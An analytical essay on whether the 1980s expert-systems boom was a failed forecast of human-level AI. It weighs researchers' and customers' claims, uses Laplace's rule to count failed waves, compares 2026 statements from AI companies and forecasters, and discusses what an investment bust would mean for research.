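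Schank had set out his reasons the year before in *The Current State of AI*, where he distinguished two meanings of AI, a science of how minds work and a technology for getting computers to do new things. The agencies that funded AI cared about the technology, and he expected that they would soon tell researchers to "put up or shut up". He himself defined AI as the science of programs that change themselves for the better through experience, and admitted that this definition would disqualify most people in the field. He considered an expert system for making paint neither good science nor serious technology. He was most fascinated by the possibility that computers would someday surpass people, which he called the "ultimate fantasy".

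Schank's position is good evidence for Muehlhauser's claim, because he wanted to build machines that think and regarded the boom as a distraction. Ten years before the panel, though, the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had told Schank he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do what he had promised in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said in Austin, adding that he might not manage it in fifty.

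John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would stop paying for research. He went through four mistakes that a customer might make:

- *Tasks*: believing that AI programs could do more kinds of work than they could.
- *Skill*: believing that staff could build a system after a day's tutorial.
- *Success rate*: believing that every project would work.
- *Performance*: believing that a finished system would never make an error.

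In each case he thought that customers would simply become better informed. He said that some people had a "science fiction view" and thought computers could do just about anything. When he asked how a program could help in their own jobs, they became cautious, and he was often the one suggesting a grander role for it. He spoke from experience, having spent years talking to DEC about what XCON could and could not do. He also had a reason to be reassuring, because the Carnegie Group, which he had helped found the previous year, depended on such customers.

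He was too relaxed about skill. One audience member replied that the companies preparing their staff with a book and a tutorial did have high expectations, and the later history of shells supports this. Another, from one of America's fifty largest companies, said its four-person AI group was looking for modest applications and did not claim to be doing AI. The group had already begun to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems" and was trying to drop the term "AI" altogether. Schank said he would be happier if the man called them smart programmers working on hard problems.

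Someone also asked for the names of successful systems other than XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named three, along with four or five at DEC, but admitted that he did not know how much the companies used the first three. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years. He seems to have been right, since 440 business systems were on record by 1993.

Minsky was not on this panel, although popular accounts often put him there beside Schank. The other speakers were Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, and B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University. Minsky's name comes up because Waldrop had met him that week at a seminar run by the writer Isaac Asimov. Fortune paired Minsky and Schank as critics of expert systems in the same year, which may be how the two events got mixed up.

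### People who expected more

The best evidence against Muehlhauser also comes from Schank. A property developer with a doctorate in biology had approached him with a plan for an industrial park where every company would build expert systems. Schank said he didn't much believe in them. The developer was astonished, and said it was terrific to get a computer to model everything somebody knows, so that it was "just like a person". Schank told him nobody knew how to do that yet. The developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

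The developer in this anecdote was ready to invest in the boom because he believed it had already produced something close to HLMI. This is a single anecdote, told for laughs by a man who disliked expert systems, and the developer may have meant only that a program could stand in for a particular specialist. But John McDermott had met people with similar ideas. At Asimov's seminar, Waldrop found that members of the public made essentially no distinction between AI and computers in general. They were very confident that researchers could do anything, but expected quite little when he asked for particulars. A buyer could easily have a vague belief in thinking machines and still take a sober view of the program on offer.

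Chandrasekaran recalled that "even five years ago" people in AI talked about how they were going to clone the human mind, which had frightened him. He later complained that the magazine had garbled his remarks, and some of the printed sentences make no sense, so the quoted wording is unreliable. If the gist is right, researchers were still making claims about general intelligence around 1979, several years after Muehlhauser thinks they had mostly stopped. It also implies that such talk had died down by 1984, when the boom was well under way, which supports Muehlhauser's thesis.

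Critics outside the field also understood the claims as general. In 1983 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books compared the Fifth Generation project to Simon and Newell's old forecast that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind, and wrote that this ambition was as absurd as it had been 25 years earlier. The reviewer granted that computers had made progress with written words, and with speech in tightly controlled settings, and that the Japanese would probably build remarkable hardware. But if "judgment", "reason" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, the project's chances of full success were "very dim". Such words make the claims of the 1980s hard to sort. When DARPA or Feigenbaum spoke of machines that reason, they could point to MYCIN, which did reason in a sense, but a reader without that background would picture something much closer to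 a person.

### The argument about jobs

Claims about the economy should be considered separately, because they could be true or false whether or not HLMI was achieved. Waldrop found that the public's fears were as strong as its hopes. One fear, which he called the "Frankenstein Anxiety", was of becoming superfluous and out of work. He told the researchers in Austin that expert advisers would put people out of jobs, at least for a time, and that people in the field should have something sensible to say about it.

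Nilsson had raised the subject at the international AI conference in Karlsruhe in August 1983. He also wrote on occupations and income for a collection of papers on the effects of AI put together by IIASA (1983), a research institute in Austria with members from both sides of the Iron Curtain. Other contributors came from Britain, Japan, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. In the *AI Magazine* article he argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people ought to welcome this because most would rather do something other than their present jobs. He thought they were apprehensive for two reasons, one economic and one psychological. He later told his critics that the real problems were how to distribute income and how people could spend their time rewardingly, not unemployment itself.

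Five readers replied in the magazine's Winter 1985 issue. Robert Park of Ohio had shown friends the sentence about twenty or fifty years, and a typical response was that AI scientists had been watching too much television. Park doubted that a machine would ever master a language just by listening and watching, as every child does. Nilsson answered that Park must think either that the technical problems were too hard or that living things have some special ingredient. Nilsson said he would not bet on either being a lasting barrier.

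David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania attacked the economics. The average working week had last become shorter some fifty years earlier. Since then there had been great progress in automation, and many more people had jobs than in the 1930s. Employment and unemployment would both go on, he thought, and displaced car workers would suffer while computer scientists speculated. He asked how often a factory had held a vote on whether to automate. Nilsson replied by describing three options:

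1. Automate, and the worker loses a dull job and the income from it.
2. Don't automate, and the worker keeps both.
3. Automate, and use the extra output to pay people an income that does not depend on work.

He wrote that a vote between the first two was a "rigged election" and that engineers could deliver only half of the third. Joop Schopman, a Dutch academic, had already explained why the other half would be hard. A government that pays people who do not work needs to tax the owners of the automated factories, and the owners will move to a country with lower taxes. He thought only an international agreement could work. Nilsson complained that Schopman had offered no solution of his own, but that does little to answer the point about taxes.

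Drager's history and Nilsson's forecast rest on different assumptions about machines, which is why they seem to contradict each other. When factories automated in the past, displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI stays narrow, there will always be such tasks, and Drager's fifty years are good evidence of what to expect. Nilsson assumed machines that could do nearly everything. That would leave far fewer tasks to move to, although people might still find work while the machines were scarce, as Simon had argued in 1960. Nilsson's claim about the economy therefore depended on a claim about general intelligence, while Feigenbaum's warning about Japan required only that many narrow programs would each be valuable.

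Jim Kornell, who worked for a research company in California, made an economic claim of the second kind. Kenya had few specialists in diseases of the uterus, and its women had nearly ten children each on average. Kornell wrote that an expert system could supply the expertise for far less than it cost to train doctors abroad, and that existing technology was good enough. This was probably optimistic, since MYCIN's builders never got their program onto the wards of their own hospital. But his proposal did not require a machine that thinks like a person. Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida doubted that poor countries would benefit unless somebody gave them capital and technical knowledge along with the software.

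### How far the thesis holds

The table sorts some of the decade's claims into general, narrow and economy-wide ones.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind | Stated deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, quoting McCarthy | 1981 | A "truly intelligent machine" | General | 4 to 400 years |
| Fifth Generation committee | 1982 | Intelligence that would "approach that of a human being" | General | None firm; hoped for a great leap in about ten years |
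| Fortune | 1982 | "Genuine intelligence" may be near | General, as a question | None |
| Schwartz | 1983 | Computers that "dwarf human intelligence" | General | A couple of centuries |
| Feigenbaum | 1983 | "The era of reasoning machines is inevitable" | Economy-wide, perhaps general | None |
| Schank | 1983 | Computers may surpass people | General | "Someday" |
| Nilsson, on many AI scientists | 1984 | AI will equal and surpass human mental abilities | General | 20 to 50 years |
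| Nilsson, for himself | 1984 | Far less need for human toil | Economy-wide | None |
| Schank's property developer | 1984 | Expert systems are "just like a person" | General | Already true |
| John McDermott | 1984 | Many more useful AI systems in companies | Narrow | A few more years |
| Moravec | 1988 | Machines equal to people | General | 2010 |

The table includes many general claims because those are the ones in dispute, so it doesn't show how common they were. Vendors mostly talked about approving credit cards, designing brakes and choosing wine, and almost nobody collected what they said. The last column is useful for comparing the claims with earlier forecasts. In 1960 Simon had predicted human-level machines within twenty years, and in 1967 Minsky had predicted them within a generation. In the table, only the Japanese committee and the developer put anything like HLMI within twenty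 years, and neither was an AI researcher making a forecast. Nilsson's colleagues put it at twenty years or more, and the other researchers gave dates too distant or vague to plan an investment around.

Muehlhauser is right, then, about what customers were buying, and the evidence is better than he made it look. The price lists, products and complaints all concern particular tasks. John McDermott's account of his customers and the man with an AI group of four fit the thesis more closely than a list of published forecasts can, because they describe what buyers expected for their money. There were exceptions, such as the property developer, but nobody knows how many.

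The thesis is weaker as an account of what researchers believed. Nilsson told readers of the field's own magazine that many of their colleagues expected HLMI within fifty years, which he would hardly have done if this had been an eccentric view. In the middle of the boom, Schank still wanted HLMI, and Lenat was designing a program that he thought would lead to it. Unlike in the 1960s, researchers no longer predicted that it would arrive soon, and, with Lenat as the main exception, they mostly did not present expert systems as the way to get there.

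Muehlhauser's question also allowed only two answers, HLMI or narrow commercial products. The claims that persuaded governments were about military strength and national wealth, and they fit neither answer. People could act on them without expecting a thinking machine soon. Schwartz, for example, thought the Japanese goals were unrealistic and machine intelligence was a couple of centuries away, yet he agreed with Feigenbaum that American research had to get organised.

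## What the episode says about forecasts of general AI

A common argument against today's forecasts is that people have overhyped AI before, so the new forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Forecasters call this the outside view, which means grouping similar past cases and expecting the next one to turn out like them. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in some fields, but add that people rarely justify grouping the cases beyond saying that they look alike.

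People who argue that forecasts of general AI have failed before usually cite the forecasts of the 1950s and 60s and the expert-systems boom. The early forecasts fit, because Simon and Minsky published general claims that did not come true by their deadlines. By Hans Moravec's account, which Muehlhauser quotes, John McCarthy also founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The boom fits less well. Most customers were buying programs for particular tasks, and the researchers who still expected human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) mostly put it twenty years or more away. If the boom did not produce a failed forecast of general AI, the argument has one case instead of two.

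### One failed wave or two

A rule worked out by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that something has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of succeeding on each try, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. After *n* failures in a row, low values of *p* have become more plausible than high ones, in proportion to (1 - *p*)ⁿ, which is the chance of failing *n* times running. The chance of success on the next try is the average of *p* under those weights:

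$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

If each wave of forecasts counts as a try, and a try succeeds when HLMI arrives roughly when the forecasters expect it, then today's forecasters have a 1/4 chance of being right after two failed waves and a 1/3 chance after one. Someone who is sceptical because of two failures should therefore be almost as sceptical after one.

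The change is small because each further failure lowers the chance by less than the one before. The first lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3, the second lowers it to 1/4, and a tenth would lower it only from 1/11 to 1/12. The starting assumption matters more. Even odds before any evidence are generous for the claim that a machine will match people at nearly everything by a certain date. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 10, as if eight waves had already failed, gets 1/11 after one real failure and 1/12 after two.

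Evidence about present systems matters even more. Suppose someone thinks the abilities of today's systems are five times as likely if the forecasts are right as if they are wrong. With one failed wave, the starting odds of 1 to 2 become 5 to 2, or a 71% chance that the forecasts are right. With two failed waves, the chance is 63%. Someone who thinks the evidence points just as strongly the other way ends up at 9% or 6%. The two people differ by more than fifty points, while whether the 1980s count as a failed wave changes either person's estimate by at most nine.

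Unlike years, waves have no fixed length, which is another problem with counting them. By the same reasoning, the chance of success within the next *m* tries after *n* failures is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Seventy years passed between the Dartmouth workshop and 2026 without HLMI, so if each year counts as a try, the chance of HLMI in the next ten is 10/81, or 12%. Counting in decades gives 11%, and counting in months gives 12.5%. This method treats 1958 and 2026 as equally good years for building HLMI, which is a weakness. But it does not depend on predictions made in the 1980s, because no machine matched people in those years, whether or not anyone had promised one.

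Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing patterns of this kind by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it. The count of AI waves could easily have been different. If Japan had not announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, or if Feigenbaum had not toured American computer science departments warning about it, the Pentagon's programme might have been much smaller. Writers today might then describe the 1980s as a quiet decade of useful business software, even though HLMI would have been just as hard to build.

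Later accounts of failed forecasts can also exaggerate them. In *AI: great expectations* (1988), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks described the expert-systems bust while it was happening. As an example of earlier folly, he mentioned a Stanford professor who had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would converse in English with neural networks. When Brooks republished the column 37 years later, he went back to the professor's paper. The professor, Bernard Widrow, had written that people would teach his planned machine "with the language of men, not with machine language", and Brooks admitted overstating the claim. He still thought the claim was unwarranted when Widrow made it, since it took decades of research and networks with more than a billion times as many adjustable weights. But he granted that Widrow was right about the direction, as people now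 do ask neural networks to write programs.

Some of the 1980s forecasts have not even expired. Nilsson's colleagues allowed up to fifty years in 1984, which takes them to 2034.

The expert-systems boom is still relevant to forecasting, as an example of failed sales forecasts rather than failed forecasts of general AI. The highest forecast of the AI market in 1990 was probably about 30 times too high, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts of how much companies will spend on AI.

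### Telling the kinds of claim apart

Speakers often use the same words for claims that need different evidence, so before comparing a new forecast with an old one, it helps to check whether each speaker names a task. John McDermott promised DEC a program that would configure orders for one computer, the VAX-11/780, and get at least 75% of them right. The planners of the Fifth Generation promised machines whose intelligence would "approach that of a human being". Both were describing programs that would reason from stored knowledge, but McDermott's claim was narrow and the planners' was close to a general one.

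The 1986 projection of $800 million in expert-system sales by 1990 had a date, so anyone could see in 1990 that it was wrong, but it was a forecast of sales rather than of general AI. Feigenbaum gave no date when he told Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable", so no event could ever show that he was mistaken.

To judge forecasts of HLMI, it matters most whether success on one task is evidence about others. MYCIN matched Stanford's specialists on meningitis, but its inference engine could diagnose other kinds of problems only after someone wrote new rules. Its success was therefore some evidence that rules could handle other diagnostic tasks if someone wrote them, but very little evidence about conversation or common sense. Lenat, by contrast, expected Cyc to learn most things by reading once it knew enough. If he had been right, progress on one body of knowledge would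 have led to progress on all the others, and Cyc would have been a real step towards HLMI.

It also helps to ask what would count as failure. DARPA set distance and speed targets for its autonomous vehicle, so everyone could see how far it fell short. The Fifth Generation project's official technical goal was only to do research on a subject, so its engineers met the goal by doing the research. When a claim is vague, Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version that events could contradict, without weakening it to help a friend or exaggerating it to embarrass an opponent. This is hard to do with Feigenbaum's claim about reasoning machines. If he meant programs like MYCIN, they already existed, and if he meant machines that reason about anything, he was making a claim about general AI without giving a date.

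A forecaster may profit when others believe the forecast. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, according to Haigh's column on the bust in Communications of the ACM, and he called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Such an interest is a reason to give less weight to a claim that rests only on the speaker's word, but it does not show that the claim is wrong. DEC had an interest in boasting about XCON, which did save it money. Drew McDermott warned in 1984 that inflated expectations might end in disaster. At the time, employers were offering well-paid jobs to anyone with a few months' experience in AI. He and his listeners had little to gain from the warning, which is one reason to have taken it seriously.

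### Four statements from 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites the amended prospectus for revenue of $33.24 billion in the nine months to the end of September. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) gives revenue of $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. Anthropic's revenue for the nine months of 2026 was about 80 times what the whole AI industry earned in a year in the late 1980s, or roughly 30 times after allowing for inflation.

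Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the first version of the prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that loss arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules required it to record the increase in the shares' value as a loss. The operating results are more informative. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

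Growth is slowing from a very high rate. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion was 47% above the second quarter's, which implies about $11.5 billion for the second quarter and $4.8 billion for the first, so revenue had more than doubled between those two quarters. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, each accounted for at least $100,000 of revenue in the year to September. Wide interest among large companies does not distinguish this boom from the last one, because almost all the big American corporations were using expert systems or looking into them by the late 1980s, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. The Fortune 500 figure is also weak evidence of how much most customers spend, because 250 companies at the minimum would account for only $25 million.

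OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based that judgement on its own measurements. DEC's own experts also judged XCON's results when the company tested it, but any bad configuration would show up in the factory. Outsiders have no such check on OpenAI's claim until they can examine the system or its results.

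The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting organisation best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario describing one way AI could take over the work of AI research during 2027. The group also publishes its members' forecasts and revises them. These rely heavily on the trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, if models could complete tasks that take a person a day, a year later they could complete tasks that take six to eight days.

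*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050. Multiplying 80% by a half gives a 40% chance by 2050, but this is only approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

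| Statement | Tasks named | Date | Is success on one task evidence about others? | What would count as failure | Who gains from belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, $33.24 billion in nine months | None | Already past | Weakly: buyers found many uses | Errors in the accounts | Anthropic and its shareholders |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | AI research | March 2028 | Yes, if faster research improves AI at everything else | No such system by then, though OpenAI may be the judge | OpenAI and its investors |
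| AI Futures Project's forecasts | Software work, then AI research | Yes, revised from time to time | Yes, the forecasts depend on it | The doubling slows, or the dates pass | The group sells no AI, but gains attention |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert median | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | The definition already covers all of them | No single event, since half the probability lies later | Nobody directly |

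Only the institute's survey is a purely general claim. Anthropic's revenue supports narrow claims about coding and other paid work, but it is not a forecast, and someone who believes AGI is a century away can accept every number in the accounts.

The AI Futures Project has to answer an old objection, the "first-step fallacy" that Fortune warned about in 1982, which is that early success with something simple may lead nowhere. A steady trend is better evidence than one success, because a technique near its limit would be more likely to have slowed down already. But the trend is based on software tasks, which are easy to check and which programmers have written about extensively. The main question is whether systems will improve at work without those advantages, such as choosing which research question matters. Even if they do not, the group's argument could still hold if AI speeds up the invention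 of methods that do better.

In Michie's 1972 survey, the median respondent expected adult human-level machines in 20 to 50 years. In 2026 the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 24 years away. Someone could reasonably call this the strongest evidence for scepticism, because it compares what experts actually expected and does not depend on counting waves. The definitions differ, though, and more recent forecasts may put AGI too late. The institute has reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

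### General claims from companies with something to sell

The firms that sold expert systems had little to say about human-level machine intelligence. Teknowledge demonstrated a program that chose wine, and the chairman of Symbolics later denied that it had ever been an AI company. The boldest claims came mainly from a Japanese government committee, some academics and MCC, the industrial consortium that paid for Cyc. The main exception was Feigenbaum, who had a stake in several companies while he was telling Congress about reasoning machines. Academics were also becoming cautious. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, notes that the dream of human-like intelligence vanished from textbooks when early predictions proved embarrassing. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave the field's goals as making computers more useful and understanding the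 principles that make intelligence possible.

In 2026 the companies with the largest sales make the largest claims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using its AI to build better AI, which then does the same. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The plan resembles I. J. Good's argument from 1959, but it now appears in a document offering shares to the public. The company also listed AI's acceleration of its own research as a risk to investors, because its models might improve faster than its safety work. On the day the shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the advent of machine intelligence "one of the seminal moments in human history".

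The share price therefore reflects two kinds of claim. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar rights, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A buyer might pay that much because they expect sales of coding tools to keep growing, or because they expect AI to take over most office work, and the price cannot show which. It is also unsteady. Some investors had cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a single week in October, and on the first morning of trading the shares opened at a price that put it back near $2 trillion. Nothing learned about machine intelligence in those weeks justified changes that large.

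It is also harder to tell whether a forecast serves the speaker's interest. In September, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, which looks like a statement against his own interest. Haigh would not give him much credit for it. He borrows the word "critihype" from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, for warnings that advertise the power of the product they warn about. In 2023, hundreds of machine learning experts, many of them senior managers, signed a one-sentence statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Haigh thinks such statements reinforce the view that AI matters more than anything else.

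His suspicion is fair for warnings that require no sacrifice from the people who make them, and it suggests a way to test other warnings. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus committed Anthropic to admit outside evaluators whatever other companies did, but not to slow down unless the whole industry did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that three weeks later, on listing day, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and not give in to business or political pressure. He made the promise as Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If the company delays a model that its shareholders want, the warnings will deserve more weight than they do now.

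### Is it the same kind of boom?

Senator compares the two booms but sets aside whether large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, will lead to AGI. He sees LLMs as another way to capture knowledge. Knowledge engineers wrote it down by hand, whereas LLMs absorb it from the internet, where it is plentiful and sometimes wrong. LLMs have also become fashionable among researchers, as expert systems did. The number of papers with LLMs in their titles at the main American AI conference rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985. Senator also cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. There is no comparable figure for the 1980s, because Gill followed systems that had already reached commercial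 use.

He thinks a boom can end in one of three ways:

- *Disillusionment*: expectations were unrealistic, so funding dries up and researchers rename their projects. He puts expert systems here.
- *Realism*: the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and it becomes a component of larger systems.
- *Explosion*: the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

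He hopes for realism and thinks it by far the most likely ending, but he does not rule out an explosion. His three endings overlap more than he suggests. Internet shares crashed in 2000, yet the internet still transformed the world, so the same technology led to both disillusionment and an explosion. The ending also depends on whose expectations are considered. Rules engines met the modest expectations of banks and insurers in the same years that expert systems disappointed almost everyone who had bought shares.

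Senator's comparison is strongest on what happens inside a company. Expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job, and database firms absorbed the useful ideas. LLMs also have to fit around a company's records and routines, which probably explains many of the failed pilots. His comparison of the hardware is less convincing. Small companies made Lisp machines and sold them mostly to laboratories, so the machines could not keep up with general-purpose workstations. Nvidia and other very rich companies sell specialized LLM chips in large numbers, so that cause of the 1980s collapse is much weaker today.

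Haigh draws other parallels that are less flattering to the present. In both periods, he writes, people applied the name "AI" to an arbitrary collection of technologies only loosely connected to human thought, and the work needed the fastest computers available. He also lists differences, including that twentieth-century AI was mostly academic, funded by governments, and rarely left the laboratory. Investors fund the present boom, and it reaches people through the platforms of large technology companies. He thinks faith that bigger language models will lead to AGI, rather than proven savings, drives the investment. If he is right, investors are betting on a general claim, whereas customers in the 1980s mostly bet on narrow ones, so the 1980s are a poor precedent for how this bet will end.

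Part of his case is dated because it relied on evidence from 2024, when few companies had shown major savings from generative AI. Anthropic's accounts do not measure savings either, but customers seldom multiply their spending by 13 in a year on something that does no work for them. He also gave ChatGPT six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about switching doors on a game show to win a car, and it got all six wrong. In one, the host opened a door and showed the car, and ChatGPT still advised switching to another door. This brittleness was much like MYCIN's, but six puzzles given to a 2024 model are weak evidence about later ones.

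The main reply to both comparisons is that one current model does many unrelated tasks without anyone writing new rules. The history that Muehlhauser quotes also reports that the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use in 1988 and 500 more in development. Each needed its own knowledge base, which people had to maintain. A company today can use the same model to draft a contract, find a fault in a program and translate a manual. Haigh himself says that a model trained once on a huge body of text can serve many purposes. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that neural networks, unlike most methods of traditional AI, proved "both generalizable and practical". In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students applied neural networks to speech recognition at Microsoft, and within months the networks matched a system the company had been developing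 for more than a decade.

The success of an expert system such as MYCIN was evidence that a team could succeed at a similar task if it spent several more years writing rules. Improving a single LLM, by contrast, raises its scores on many tasks at once. That is a good reason not to treat the present boom as another attempt at the same thing, as people do when they count AI booms as successive waves.

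The founders of AI had also thought their methods were general, and in 1958 Simon and Newell offered a few varied programs as evidence. But people had written each program separately, so the list showed that programmers could automate many tasks, not that one machine could do them all. A better objection to treating breadth as evidence of general intelligence is that a system may do a thousand tasks and still lack something that the rest require. Brooks argued in 1988 that intelligence is a large collection of simpler processes, which researchers would have to work out one by one. LLMs have acquired more of these processes together than he seems to have expected, but that doesn't show they have all of them. In 2025 he called generative AI one of two current "maelstroms of hype".

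### A bust would settle little about general AI

Investors can lose money on a technology that works. Haigh gives the example of American railways in the late nineteenth century, which transformed the country while European investors paid for far too many lines. J. P. Morgan built his fortune by buying up the struggling ones. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Haigh notes that it later dropped out of the top 50, although its sales and profits had grown. Investors had correctly expected the internet to matter but had overvalued Cisco's shares.

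The same can happen in AI because a share price depends on things that a general forecast leaves out, including how soon the money arrives, which company gets it, and what that company has promised to pay in the meantime. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate, although the company held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold the new shares. If revenue stopped growing, the company would be in serious difficulty within a few years, even if HLMI were ten years away and its researchers knew how to build it. It could also prosper for decades by selling software that never came close to HLMI.

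Investors who also trade with the companies they invest in add to the risk, as General Motors and Ford did when they owned shares in the firms that built their expert systems. In 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Most of these companies sell chips or computing to AI developers, so the money may return to them as sales. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

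A bust in narrow AI products also makes research on general AI harder to fund, even if the researchers promised the customers nothing. When the expert-systems market collapsed, nobody wanted to fund AI startups, and groups inside companies could no longer get resources by calling their work AI. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, so there were fewer places for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Senator adds that funders came to favour specific applications, such as image understanding, over general approaches.

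The damage was uneven. Haigh cites work showing that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and IBM's researchers had always pursued statistical speech recognition without calling it AI. He also thinks the field became more interesting, because the loss of faith in rules made room for other ideas. Judea Pearl gave reasoning under uncertainty the sound basis in probability that MYCIN's certainty factors had lacked. Hinton and others, working mostly outside the famous laboratories, revived neural networks, which led to today's systems. It is therefore unclear whether the bust delayed HLMI or brought it closer.

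A bust now would reach research more directly. Governments paid for most AI research in the 1980s, and the cuts came through grant committees over several years. The companies that sell the largest models now also do much of the research, and they pay for it from sales and investors' money. A forecaster can allow for this by making two forecasts and combining them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 if investment continues and a 30% chance if there is a bust, and thinks a bust has a 40% chance of happening. The combined forecast is

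$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.42.$$

On these numbers, someone who became certain that a bust was coming would lower the forecast from 42% to 30%. That is a real drop, but much smaller than people usually have in mind when they predict that the AI bubble will burst.
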